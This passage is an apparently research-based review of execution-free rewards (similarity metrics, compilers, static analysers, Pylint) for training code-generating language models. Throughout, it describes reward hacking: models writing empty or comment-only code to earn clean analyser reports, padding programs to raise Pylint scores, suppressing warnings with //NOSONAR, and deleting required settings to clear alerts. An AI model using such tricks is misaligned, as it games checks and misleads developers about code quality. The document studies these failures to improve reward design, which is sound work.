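The researchers built these pairs to be deceptive, so the scores do not measure how often such errors occur in a model's own answers. Studies of code translation give some evidence on that. *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?* (2019) found BLEU ineffective for judging translated code. In *Beyond BLEU*, Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) tested BLEU on translations by a Meta model that converts x86 assembly, a low-level language close to machine code, into the higher-level LLVM format. They generated 1,024 random C programs that each calculate a checksum, and compiled them to assembly with and without optimisation. After the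 model translated the assembly, they compiled each translation back to assembly, measured its similarity to the original and ran it to see whether the checksum matched.

| Compilation | Metric | Average if correct | Average if incorrect | Correlation with correctness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not optimised | BLEU | 0.77 | 0.77 | −0.03 |
| Not optimised | CodeBLEU | 0.84 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
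| Optimised | BLEU | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Optimised | CodeBLEU | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

Programs often failed despite scores above 0.9 or worked despite scores below 0.7. The correlations cover only translations that compiled, which excludes the most obvious failures and probably lowers the agreement between scores and test results. They also use one translation per program, so they measure that agreement across different programs, not across different translations of the same program.

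Scores for correct and incorrect programs also overlap in concurrent code, where several threads run at once. In *CONCUR* (2026), correct programs had a median CodeBLEU of 0.536, somewhat above that of incorrect programs, but many incorrect programs scored higher than correct ones. Two models with very low pass rates still averaged 0.47 to 0.50, within the 0.45 to 0.58 range of most models.

Near-copies are especially common when the task is to edit existing code. On Ren and colleagues' bug-fixing data, three systems had BLEU scores between 90 and 93, but programmers rated their output 1.4 to 2.0 out of 5 on average. A fix typically changes only a few tokens, so a system could score well by returning the buggy function almost unchanged. The survey *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025) describes the same problem in code review. A similarity reward for patches can avoid this problem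 by comparing only the edits, so that unchanged code adds nothing to the reward.

A model can also raise its score by matching the reference's style. In *Improving ChatGPT Prompt for Code Generation*, Liu, Bao and colleagues (2023) raised ChatGPT's CodeBLEU from 28 to 50 on a Java benchmark by changing only the prompt. The new prompt described the surrounding class and asked for concise code without comments. It also specified the benchmark's variable names and listed the functions that the reference solution calls. Only 31 of the 100 resulting programs that the researchers checked behaved like the reference. On a translation task, 59 of 100 did, although CodeBLEU was slightly lower at 49. The researchers did not check the answers to the original prompt, so some of the gain may reflect better programs. But instructions about names and comments can raise the score without making the program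 more correct.

### Longer and harder tasks

Incorrect near-copies are harder to detect when programs are longer. The same one-token error reduces BLEU to 0.86 in a 20-token program, 0.95 in a 50-token program and 0.99 in a 200-token program. Dristi and Dwyer found a similar pattern in their deceptive pairs, where all four metrics made larger errors on whole programs than on single functions.

Harder tasks probably also leave more room for correct programs to differ from the reference. Nogueira and colleagues sorted problems into four difficulty levels by the length and complexity of the Python reference solutions, so the harder problems are largely those with longer solutions. For each level, the table gives the average CodeBLEU of the models' Python answers, and the chance that a single attempt succeeds, across languages, for the strongest model and one of the weakest.

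| Level | Problems | CodeBLEU, Python | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (easiest) | 796 | 0.61 | 77% | 39% |
| 1 | 520 | 0.44 | 51% | 9% |
| 2 | 261 | 0.35 | 31% | 2% |
| 3 (hardest) | 74 | 0.28 | 20% | 3% |

Similarity and success fall together, a pattern that inflates agreement between them when researchers pool tasks. The table does not show whether similarity separates correct from incorrect answers at any level. Similarity scores may fall because more answers are wrong, because correct answers vary more, or both. The benchmark also compares each answer with up to 250 reference solutions and keeps the best match, so an unusual correct program can score well more easily than it could under a reward that uses a single reference.

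None of these studies reports separately for easy and hard tasks how well similarity agrees with test results within a task. Both kinds of error are likely to increase with program length, which suggests that similarity works less well on hard tasks. However, it fairly reliably separates solutions to the right problem from unrelated code. It could therefore help on a hard task while most rollouts are far from a solution, but become misleading once most are nearly correct.

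## Compilers and static analysers as rewards

Compilers and static analysers need only the program, so developers can use them to score code for tasks without tests or the reference solutions that similarity rewards require.

### What a tool can find without running the program

| Check | Example of what it finds |
| --- | --- |
| Syntax | a missing bracket |
| Names | `number` where the parameter is called `numbers` |
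| Types | an attempt to divide a whole list by 2 |
| Control flow | a line after `return`, which can never run |
| Data flow | text typed by a user that ends up inside a database query |

Languages differ in how many of these checks a program must pass to compile. Java and C++ compilers check names and types. Python's compilation step checks little beyond syntax, so a misspelled variable name goes unnoticed until the program reaches that line. Python developers use separate tools for the other checks, such as Pylint and the type checker MyPy.

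Data-flow checks take the most work. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for SQL injection, an attack in which a user types text that changes the meaning of a database query. The detector first rewrites the program so that each variable is assigned only once, which makes values easier to trace. It then marks where user input enters the program and which calls send queries to the database. It reports a vulnerability if input can reach one of those calls without passing through a safeguard.

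*Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (Yifan Zhang, 2025) proposes rewarding a coding agent for each step of its work. Part of the reward comes from language servers, the programs that code editors use to find where names are defined and to detect problems in the current file. An edit that reduces the reported problems raises the reward. Zhang proves that, without discounting, a step that improves every component of the score never gets a negative reward. The proof doesn't cover whether the edit helps with the task, and deleting a faulty function also reduces the reported problems.

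### Why a clean report doesn't show that a program is correct

No tool can decide correctness for every program. To see why, take any program P and write a median function that first runs P, ignores its output, and then returns the correct median. This function is correct exactly when P eventually stops, so a tool that could decide correctness for every program could also decide whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do that. The same argument applies to most questions about what a program does, including whether a dangerous line ever runs.

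Analysers therefore approximate, and their designers choose which mistakes to accept. Yao and colleagues accepted more false alarms in order to catch more vulnerabilities.

Turing's result still allows proofs about particular programs, and verification tools can prove that a program meets a precise specification. But compilers and tools like Pylint aren't given a specification, so they can't check whether a program does its task.

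Analysers also make many mistakes about the defects they are supposed to find. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) compared alerts from the analysers Semgrep and Bandit with separate security checks on three Python benchmarks. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested a third analyser, CodeQL, on the CWEval benchmark. The first three rows below cover working programs by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, and the last covers code by three GPT models. The AUC, calculated from the other two columns, measures how well the analyser separates secure from insecure code.

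| Benchmark | Insecure code flagged | Secure code flagged | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SecEvalPlus | 4% | 2% | 0.51 |
| BaxBench | 32% | 36% | 0.48 |
| RiskyPy | 94% | 86% | 0.54 |
| CWEval | 34% | 18% | 0.58 |

All four are close to the 0.50 expected from random scoring. RiskyPy should be the most favourable, because it includes only tasks where an analyser had flagged a model's solution. The analysers flag nearly all of its insecure programs, but they also flag most of the secure ones.

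### Pylint's score

Some analysers summarise their findings in a single number, which makes them easy to use as a reward. According to its documentation, Pylint gives each run a score with a maximum of 10 and lets users replace the formula. The help text quoted in *What do the various variables in the PyLint evaluation*, a programmers' question-and-answer page, gives this default:

score = 10 − 10 × (5 × errors + warnings + refactors + conventions) / statements

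According to the Pylint manual page published by Arch Linux, errors are probable bugs and warnings are problems specific to Python. Refactor messages flag poor structure, and convention messages flag breaches of a coding standard.

The formula divides by the number of statements, so a model can raise the score by making a program longer. A ten-statement program with one error scores 10 − 10 × 5/10 = 5. If the model adds 40 clean but useless statements, such as lines that add 0 to a variable the program uses, the score rises to 10 − 10 × 5/50 = 9, with the error still there. Fixing the error instead would have added 5 points, one more than the padding did.

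Short wrong programs can score even higher. A tidy function that returns a constant can score 10. If the function has a parameter, Pylint warns about an unused argument, but a median function that returns the first element of its list avoids that warning. A correct median function of five statements scores 6.0 if it has no docstrings, the short descriptions that Pylint expects for each file and function, because it gets two convention messages. If these two median functions were in the same GRPO group, training would favour the wrong one. Ouyang and colleagues used a rescaled version of this score as a reward on its own.

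### PPOCoder: compiler feedback combined with similarity

Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced PPOCoder, an early system that rewarded compilation and similarity together. They used it to train CodeT5, a model with up to 770 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The reward for a program is

reward = compiler term + AST match + data-flow match − KL penalty

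The compiler term depends on whether the task has unit tests:

| What the program does | Compiler term with tests | Compiler term without tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fails to compile | −1 | −1 |
| Compiles but crashes | −0.6 | +1 |
| Runs but fails a test | −0.3 | +1 |
| Passes all tests | +1 | +1 |

The two match terms are the same as in CodeBLEU, and each is between 0 and 1.

Without tests, a trivial program that compiles gets the full compiler term of 1. It shares almost nothing with the reference, so its total is about 1 before the KL penalty. A nearly complete solution with a missing bracket gets −1 from the compiler and at most 2 from the match terms, so its total is at most 1. A compiling copy of the reference gets 3. Only the match terms and the KL penalty discourage the model from writing trivial programs.

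Shojaee and colleagues evaluated their model on a task with no tests, completing the last 25 tokens of a Python function. Training raised the share of completions that compiled from 52.1% to 97.7%, while the share identical to the original code stayed at 42.6%. They point out that the model was not just writing simple code that compiles easily, since its output stayed as close to the originals as before. But these figures also give no sign that more of the completions were correct. *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) had reported a similar result for an earlier system, CompCoder. Compilation rose from 46.8% to 94.5% compared with the underlying model, while similarity to the original code stayed at about 64.5%.

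The best evidence for this kind of reward comes from translation between programming languages. Shojaee and colleagues trained models to translate without using any tests, then ran the tests of a separate benchmark, TransCoder, on the results. They removed benchmark functions that also appeared in the training data. These are the averages over six language pairs among C++, Java and Python:

| Outcome | Before PPOCoder | After PPOCoder |
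| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 31.9% | 56.3% |
| Compile error | 43.2% | 13.3% |
| Crash | 11.1% | 11.5% |
| Wrong output | 10.0% | 13.4% |
| Ran out of time | 4.1% | 5.6% |

Compile errors fell by 30 percentage points and correct translations rose by 24, so most of the improvement in compilation carried over to correctness. A likely reason is that a translator starts with a working algorithm, so a compiler can find many of its mistakes. The benefit was smaller where the compiler checks less. In translations from Java to Python, compile errors fell from 35.5% to 0.2%, but correct translations rose only from 37.4% to 52.1%, and timeouts nearly doubled to 16.7%.

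Compiler feedback may not account for most of the improvement. In an ablation, which removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, Shojaee and colleagues trained Java-to-Python translators with different parts of the reward. About 61% of the original model's outputs compiled.

| Match terms in the reward | Compiles, no compiler term | Compiles, with compiler term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data flow | 67.4% | 73.2% |
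| AST | 80.1% | 87.4% |
| Both | 87.9% | 92.1% |

The AST match reward alone raised the compilation rate by about 20 points, even though it didn't use the compiler. Adding the compiler term raised the rate by another 4 to 7 points, but the compiler term alone made only a minor difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that a single yes-or-no signal at the end of a program is too sparse.

Another ablation shows that the share of programs that compile and the share that are correct do not always rise or fall together. The models were trained on APPS, a set of programming problems with tests, and then wrote programs for MBPP, a set of short Python tasks.

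| Reward | Compiles | Passes the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 50.1% | 3.4% |
| Compiler and tests | 71.2% | 16.4% |
| Compiler, tests and data-flow match | 75.4% | 21.2% |
| Compiler, tests and AST match | 90.2% | 18.3% |
| All four | 96.5% | 26.1% |

Adding the AST match produced far more programs that compile than adding the data-flow match did, but fewer that work. On APPS itself, the gains were largest on introductory problems, where success with one attempt per problem rose from 3.6% to 5.2%. It rose from 0.9% to 1.0% on interview problems and from 0.2% to 0.5% on competition problems.

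Later systems kept the graded penalties. *Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs* (2024) uses the same four values. *RLPF* (2026), which trains models to write fast code, gives −0.05 if the answer contains no program, 0 if the program doesn't compile, 0.05 if it crashes and 0.10 if its output is wrong. These values are meant to give GRPO some variation to learn from on hard tasks, where nearly every early attempt fails. They teach the model to write programs that run, but a program that just prints a constant also gets 0.10, so only the reward for correct programs can teach the model to produce the right output.

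### Training on compilation or clean reports alone

Models have learned to exploit compiler rewards. Python accepts a blank program, and Wang and colleagues describe how reinforcement learning can therefore lead a model to produce code that compiles but is far from what it would normally write. In code completion, if the given fragment already compiles, the model can get the reward by adding almost nothing. Wang and colleagues responded by adding a KL penalty and a minimum length, and by counting blank output as a failure.

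*Coarse-Tuning Models of Code with Reinforcement Learning Feedback* (Jain, Adiole et al., 2023) shows a similar failure in Java. The task was to add three integers and print "bust" if the sum was at least 22, and "win" otherwise. A model trained only on compiler feedback wrote a program that passed every static check but made no sense. Another model, trained only on feedback from a neural network meant to distinguish generated code from the reference, wrote a program that closely resembled the reference but contained trivial errors.

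Their system, RLCF, combines the two signals. If a program fails to compile, the trainer cuts it off at the first error and gives a reward of −1 there, so that the penalty falls near the mistake. If the program compiles, its reward comes entirely from the neural network. CodeScaler, a learned scorer for contest programs, similarly uses its learned score only for programs that pass a syntax check.

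RLCF never runs the programs during training, yet it improved test results for all three models that Jain and colleagues tried on short Java tasks. The share of programs that passed the tests rose by only 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points, while the share that compiled rose by 6 to 11 points. But in PPOCoder's translations, correctness rose almost as much as the compilation rate. The two studies used different models and rewards, but one plausible explanation for the difference is that a program written from scratch can have the wrong algorithm, which a compiler can't detect.

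Yao and colleagues had the same problem with a security analyser. In early experiments they rewarded the model only for getting a clean report, and it learned to write empty code or nothing but comments.

### ReaL: program analysis combined with unit tests

ReaL rewards code using both a static analyser and unit tests. The quality score is 1 if the analyser finds no problems and 0 otherwise, and the functionality score is the share of tests passed. The reward is the average of the two, or −1 if the program can't run.

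ReaL uses detectors for security and maintainability. The researchers wrote their own data-flow checks for 18 categories of security weakness, including SQL injection and the use of broken encryption, and used MyPy to find maintainability problems such as missing type annotations and mismatched types. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on three sets of Python tasks. SecCodePLT+ (164 test tasks) covers many kinds of security weakness, SafeSQL (85) covers database queries, and APPS+ (519) contains algorithmic problems that the researchers checked for maintainability.

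The ablation removes one half of the reward at a time. Each cell gives the percentages of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs that pass the tests, that have a clean report, and that do both.

| Reward | SecCodePLT+ | SafeSQL | APPS+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 30 / 39 / 11 | 65 / 88 / 59 | 59 / 16 / 11 |
| Tests only | 78 / 35 / 29 | 87 / 6 / 4 | 67 / 15 / 12 |
| Analysis only | 34 / 84 / 29 | 64 / 100 / 64 | 56 / 94 / 54 |
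| Both | 76 / 83 / 62 | 86 / 100 / 86 | 67 / 92 / 62 |

Training on the analyser alone lowered the share of programs that passed the tests in eight of nine cases, across three model sizes and three benchmarks. In the worst case, the smallest model on APPS+, the share of programs with clean reports rose from 22% to 99.8%, while the share of correct programs fell from 20% to 4%.

Training on tests alone also cut the share of SafeSQL programs with clean reports from 88% to 6%. The tests check whether a query returns the right data, which a query open to injection can still do.

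Combining the two rewards reduced correctness only slightly in the larger models. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 2 points lower on SecCodePLT+ and no lower on APPS+ than it did when trained on tests alone. The smallest model scored 15 points lower on SecCodePLT+ but 6 points higher on APPS+. In a SafeSQL example, the model learned to write safe queries before it got their logic right. This fits the researchers' observation that the quality score levelled off sooner than the test score.

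The average can still reward trivial programs. A clean function that returns a constant and fails every test gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. A program with one missing type annotation gets (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 if it passes every test and (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4 if it fails a fifth of them. In a group of these programs, the useless function would tie for the highest reward. Multiplying the two scores would give it 0, but would also give 0 to the correct program with the missing annotation. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) instead subtracts a penalty for serious Bandit findings from a reward based on tests.

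### Checking the gains with independent tests

ReaL used the same detectors to supply the reward and to measure the result, which weakens its quality figures. A model could have learned to avoid patterns that the detectors recognise without making its code safer to the same degree.

Le and colleagues checked this with hidden functional and security tests on two Qwen2.5-Coder models they had trained with GRPO. Unit tests always supplied half of the reward, and they varied the security half. One version of the security half used their own system, FALCON, which runs the program. A model writes scripts that attack the program, and fixed rules check the results for signs of a successful attack. The table gives the share of tasks where the code was correct and secure.

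| Security half of the reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReaL's analyser | 38.8% | 57.1% |
| SecCodePRM, a learned scorer | 29.5% | 54.5% |
| ReaL's analyser and SecCodePRM | 38.0% | 56.9% |
| FALCON | 49.3% | 68.7% |
| FALCON and one of the other two | 52.0% and 57.3% | 70.9% and 77.3% |

Training the smaller model with ReaL's analyser or SecCodePRM kept raising the reward, but the score on the hidden tests eventually fell, even though unit tests made up the other half of the reward. Combining the two execution-free scores didn't help, but adding either one to FALCON gave better results than FALCON alone. The analyser therefore seems to provide information that is most useful alongside evidence from running the code.

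Lunghi and colleagues found a similar gap without training. In one of their methods, an analyser checks the program after each new line. If it raises an alert, the software removes the flagged line and shows the alert to the model, which then continues. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on RiskyPy, the share of programs that worked and had no alerts rose from 10.0% to 57.1%. The share that worked and were secure, according to a separate model judge, rose only from 52.5% to 64.4%. Across all analyser-guided methods and models on this benchmark, the first measure improved significantly in all 12 comparisons and the second in only 2.

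Sometimes the models cleared an alert by removing something the task required. BaxBench tasks require web servers that accept connections from other machines, and a Semgrep rule warns against that setting. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to put the task first. This made the servers unreachable, so both the attacks and the functional tests failed. The models were writing code with an analyser's help, but a reward for clean reports would favour the same change.

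A model could also pad a program to improve its Pylint score or switch off the warnings, although neither trick appears among the failures that these training studies describe. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that handles warnings from SonarQube, an analyser for Java and other languages. When the agent considers a warning a false alarm, it adds the comment `//NOSONAR`, which hides every warning on that line. A model rewarded for clean reports could learn to add this comment everywhere. Developers can prevent this by deleting such comments before the analysis.

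*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) addresses the risk that a scorer would always rate empty code as safe. Its system penalises programs whose length differs greatly from what the model wrote before training. This blocks empty answers, but a wrong program of the usual length can still pass.

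## Five rewards compared on easy, medium and hard tasks

The studies of similarity and static analysis used different models, tasks and training methods, so their results don't show which reward works best. Ouyang and colleagues compared five rewards by training two models with the same software on tasks from the same collection. They rewarded the models for extractable code, valid syntax, a high Pylint score, similarity to a reference solution, or passing unit tests. They also compared training on easy, medium and hard tasks.

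### Diffusion models for code

Most language models write from left to right and can't go back to change a token. The two models in this study, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, are diffusion models with about 7 billion parameters each. To train such a model, the software replaces a random share of a text's tokens with a mask symbol, and the model learns to predict them from the visible tokens on both sides (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2025, *Dream-Coder 7B*).

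To write a program, the model starts with the task description followed by a row of masks. At each step it predicts the masked tokens, keeps its most confident predictions, and leaves the rest masked. It can therefore write the outline of a program first and fill in the details later. Xie and colleagues saw Dream-Coder do this on contest problems, while on short functions it wrote mostly from left to right.

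GRPO needs a small change to work with diffusion models because it uses the probability of every token in a rollout. A left-to-right model computes all of these in one pass, but a diffusion model gives useful probabilities only for masked tokens, and they depend on which other tokens are visible. DiffuCoder's training software therefore masks a random part of the rollout in one pass and the rest in another. The resulting probabilities are estimates, which adds some noise to the updates.

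Early diffusion models for code were less accurate than the best left-to-right models. *Stable-DiffCoder* (2026) reports that its model beat a left-to-right model of the same size on nearly every test. None of the five rewards depends on the order in which a model generates tokens, so the findings could carry over to left-to-right models, but Ouyang and colleagues did not train one.

### The rewards and the training tasks

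The format and syntax rewards are each 0 or 1. The other three can take values in between:

Pylint reward = Pylint score / 10

similarity reward = 0.3 × token similarity + 0.7 × AST similarity

test reward = tests passed / number of tests

The training software runs Pylint only on programs that parse. Both similarities are cosines between two lists of numbers, which equal 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common. For token similarity, the lists contain TF-IDF weights for runs of one to three tokens. TF-IDF multiplies the frequency of each run by a factor that is larger for rarer runs. For AST similarity, the lists contain the number of nodes of each type, the number of times each pair of parent and child types occurs, and the tree's maximum depth.

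Swapping two neighbouring lines leaves these counts unchanged, so the AST similarity stays at exactly 1 even if the second line needed the result of the first. Changing an operator has only a small effect. Suppose a program contains one `==`, and the squares of all its counts add up to 400. Replacing `==` with `!=` changes one node count and one pair count, so the cosine is 398/400, or 0.995. A program that repeats the reference's code also loses little, because a cosine compares proportions, not totals.

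The training tasks came from AceCode, a public collection of about 87,000 programming tasks with machine-generated tests. The collection includes each task's pass rate, which is how often an existing model solved it. Ouyang and colleagues used these pass rates to divide the tasks into easy, medium and hard sets. For each task, the policy generated ten rollouts of at most 256 tokens, and each training run went through its tasks once.

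"Easy" and "hard" therefore describe the tasks a model was trained on. Every model was then tested on HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems much harder than the other two.

According to the paper, the model writes three programs for each problem and gets credit only if all three pass every test. But seven of the ten HumanEval scores for single rewards don't fit this rule, because they don't correspond to a whole number of the benchmark's 164 problems. A score of 53.9%, for example, would mean solving about 88.4 problems. All ten scores do match a whole number of successes out of 492, the total for three attempts at each problem. The scores are therefore probably the average success rate of single attempts, which is an easier measure than the one described.

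### Results for single rewards

The table gives the percentage of problems solved after training with one reward at a time. The DiffuCoder results come from training on the hard tasks, and the Dream-Coder results probably do too.

| Reward | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, MBPP | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder, HumanEval | Dream-Coder, MBPP | Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
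| Tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 61.9 | 3.6 |
| Format | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 60.9 | 8.1 |
| Syntax | 52.0 | 58.3 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 61.9 | 7.7 |
| Pylint | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 61.8 | 4.0 |
| Similarity | 65.7 | 60.2 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 62.5 | 7.5 |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that Pylint is the most reliable execution-free reward in their setting. With DiffuCoder, it gives the highest score on all three benchmarks. Its lead over the test reward is 13.2 points on HumanEval, or about 22 problems, but only 0.9 points on MBPP and 0.6 on LiveCodeBench. The researchers acknowledge that Pylint helps Dream-Coder less. With that model, it comes first only on HumanEval, 0.6 points ahead of similarity, and its 4.0% on LiveCodeBench is about half the score of the other three execution-free rewards.

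The paper says that Pylint improves DiffuCoder "from 53.9 to 67.1" on HumanEval. Both scores come from trained models, since the paper gives no scores for either model before reinforcement learning. The gap could mean that Pylint made DiffuCoder better, that the test reward made it worse, or both.

The model trained with the format reward is a rough substitute for the missing baseline. Nearly every rollout earned that reward almost from the start, so training should have changed the model little, except perhaps to teach it to present its code properly. It scored 65.2% on HumanEval, solving three fewer problems than the model trained with the Pylint reward. If DiffuCoder started near that score, the Pylint reward helped a little and the test reward made the model much worse.

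Other runs also suggest that the test reward lowered DiffuCoder's HumanEval score. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on tests alone and on five mixtures of tests with other rewards, and all six versions scored between 48.0% and 54.1%. The low score for tests is therefore unlikely to be the result of one unlucky run, but it may be specific to this set-up. For the released version of DiffuCoder, reinforcement learning on a mixture of format and test rewards raised the HumanEval score from 72.0% to 73.2% and the MBPP score from 75.1% to 78.6%. Those scores are not comparable with the ones in the table because the test conditions were different.

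The syntax result is harder to reconcile with the idea that a quickly satisfied reward leaves a model unchanged. In the mixtures, the syntax reward levelled off early, as the format reward did. Yet DiffuCoder trained on syntax alone scored 13 points lower on HumanEval than DiffuCoder trained on format alone, and about half as high on LiveCodeBench. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that rewarding valid syntax encourages programs that parse but are wrong, which could have happened before the reward levelled off. The difference could also be due to chance, which the study can't rule out because every run used the same random seed.

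A score of 65% on HumanEval's 164 problems has a standard error of up to 3.7 points, even without any variation between training runs. For DiffuCoder, the differences between Pylint, similarity and format on this benchmark are all smaller than that. For Dream-Coder, the scores for all five rewards are within 3.4 points of each other.

The LiveCodeBench scores also depend heavily on test conditions. Ouyang and colleagues cut every answer off at 256 tokens, although many contest problems need longer programs. In their results, DiffuCoder did better than Dream-Coder with four of the five rewards. Xie and colleagues tested the released versions of both models on LiveCodeBench problems from October 2024 to May 2025, and Dream-Coder did better, solving 21.4% of them compared with DiffuCoder's 10.3%. The model versions and probably the problems differ between the two studies, but Dream-Coder's scores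 of 3.6% to 8.1% in Ouyang and colleagues' tests are low enough to suggest that something in the set-up lowered them.

### Gains from rewards without information

If a format reward can do nearly as well as Pylint, a rise in test scores after training doesn't show that the reward measured anything useful. Experiments that reward rollouts at random are stronger evidence of this.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect rewards, describes the best-known case. Training on random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains from random rewards mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics contest. Two other model families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse with random rewards.

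One explanation is clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. Xie and colleagues set the upper limit at 28%, so a token's probability can rise from 50% to 64%, but from 1% to only 1.28%. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally on average, but clipping can tilt this balance towards what the model already tends to do. Qwen's mathematics model often reasons in a code-like style, which works well for it, so strengthening this habit could raise its score.

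The review also covers a rival explanation, contamination, in which training may simply have made memorised answers easier to retrieve. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group argues that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the effect and that the strength of the starting model matters more. It also found the effect in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites further experiments where random rewards brought no consistent improvement and sometimes made reasoning worse.

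The starting model affects the results of training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment with two checkpoints of the same OLMo-2 model, saved at different stages of training. Both learned from the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards, so luck in which answers were rewarded can't explain why one gained more on average and had more varied results.

These experiments used left-to-right models, mostly on mathematics, so random rewards may not improve DiffuCoder. They still show why the comparison needs an untrained baseline and a run with random rewards, especially on HumanEval and MBPP, which date from 2021 and may have been in both models' training data. DiffuCoder's format result resembles the pattern of the random-reward gains. The format reward beats the test reward by 11.3 points on HumanEval but falls 0.9 points behind on LiveCodeBench.

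### Mixed rewards

Ouyang and colleagues also added execution-free rewards to the test reward, hoping to keep the test reward's link to correctness while giving the model more to learn from. Each cell in the next table gives the scores on HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench, in that order.

| Reward | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests | 53.9 / 60.8 / 14.9 | 69.1 / 61.9 / 3.6 |
| Tests, format | 48.0 / 58.9 / 8.9 | 68.5 / 61.6 / 8.7 |
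| Tests, format, syntax | 53.0 / 57.9 / 10.7 | 67.1 / 61.0 / 9.3 |
| Tests, format, syntax, similarity | 49.6 / 55.8 / 8.4 | 70.9 / 62.5 / 9.3 |
| Tests, format, syntax, Pylint | 54.1 / 60.1 / 10.8 | 70.3 / 60.8 / 3.9 |
| All five | 53.9 / 59.3 / 9.9 | 66.5 / 62.0 / 11.1 |

For DiffuCoder, every mixture did worse than tests alone on MBPP and LiveCodeBench. For Dream-Coder, four of the five mixtures more than doubled the LiveCodeBench score of tests alone; the exception included Pylint but not similarity. Ouyang and colleagues infer that extra rewards interfere when the model already learns from tests and help when tests alone fail. But format alone, a nearly empty reward, brought Dream-Coder to 8.1% on LiveCodeBench, which accounts for most of the mixtures' gain over tests. The mixture of all five rewards scored 3 points higher than that.

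During training, the total reward rose while the test reward stayed low and erratic. The format and syntax rewards quickly rose to near their maximum and made up most of the total. Ouyang and colleagues call this reward dominance, and warn that a model can raise a mixed reward through its easy parts without writing more working programs.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so any part of the reward that is the same for every rollout cancels out, however large it is. Suppose one of ten programs passes 30% of its tests and the other nine pass none. With tests alone, the mean is 0.03, so the best program is 0.27 above the mean and the others are 0.03 below it. If all ten answers contain extractable code, adding a format reward raises every score by 1 and leaves these differences unchanged.

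The format reward dominates the training signal only when some answers fail it. If one of the nine failing answers contains no extractable code, it scores 0, the eight other wrong programs score 1, and the best program scores 1.3. The mean is now 0.93, which puts the answer without code 0.93 below it, the best program 0.37 above it, and the eight wrong programs 0.07 above it. GRPO would make all eight more likely, even though none of them passes any test. From this group, the model mostly learns to avoid formatting errors.

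*FrameThinker* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about long videos and can take actions to look at particular frames. Each action risked a formatting error, so when the format reward was about as large as the reward for a correct answer, the model learned to skip the actions and answer at once, even if it had to guess. The developers removed the format reward. An invalid action already ended the attempt, so the model still had a reason to format its actions correctly.

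In code generation, the Pylint and similarity rewards are more likely than the format reward to dominate throughout training, because they keep varying once every answer contains valid code. Ouyang and colleagues suggest adjusting the rewards' weights, putting them on a common scale, or changing the mixture during training. None of these helps when every program in a group fails every test. The test reward is then the same for all of them, so which programs are reinforced depends only on the other rewards, whatever their weights.

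The format reward levels off early and then cancels out, so training on tests and format should give nearly the same model as training on tests alone. Yet adding format lowered DiffuCoder's LiveCodeBench score by 6.0 points and raised Dream-Coder's by 5.1. Either the brief period before format levelled off had a large lasting effect, or runs vary by several points for reasons unrelated to the reward. In both cases, Pylint's 0.6-point lead over tests on the same benchmark is too small to mean much.

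Mixtures don't save time either, because the tests still have to run. For DiffuCoder, the time per rollout rose from 29.3 seconds with tests alone to 30.3 seconds with all five rewards.

### Easy, medium and hard training tasks

Ouyang and colleagues found that the best reward changed with the difficulty of the training tasks. The table shows the leading results they report for DiffuCoder.

| Training tasks | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
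| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | similarity, 63.2 (best single reward) | – | a mixture, 14.4 |
| Medium | – | a mixture, 66.1 | a mixture, 16.2 |
| Hard | Pylint, 67.1 | Pylint, 61.7 | Pylint, 15.5 |

They conclude that similarity helps most on easy tasks, mixtures on medium ones and Pylint on hard ones. These are rankings within each set of training tasks. Similarity gave a higher HumanEval score after training on hard tasks (65.7%) than on easy ones (63.2%), but it ranked first on easy tasks because the other single rewards did even worse there. Pylint's score, for example, was at least 3.9 points lower after training on easy tasks than on hard ones.

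Their explanation is that tests give a sparse signal on hard tasks, while Pylint still gives different programs different scores. On medium tasks, more groups contain both better and worse programs, so tests contribute more and a mixed reward can use that signal. This fits the arithmetic, since informative groups are most common when a policy solves a task about half the time.

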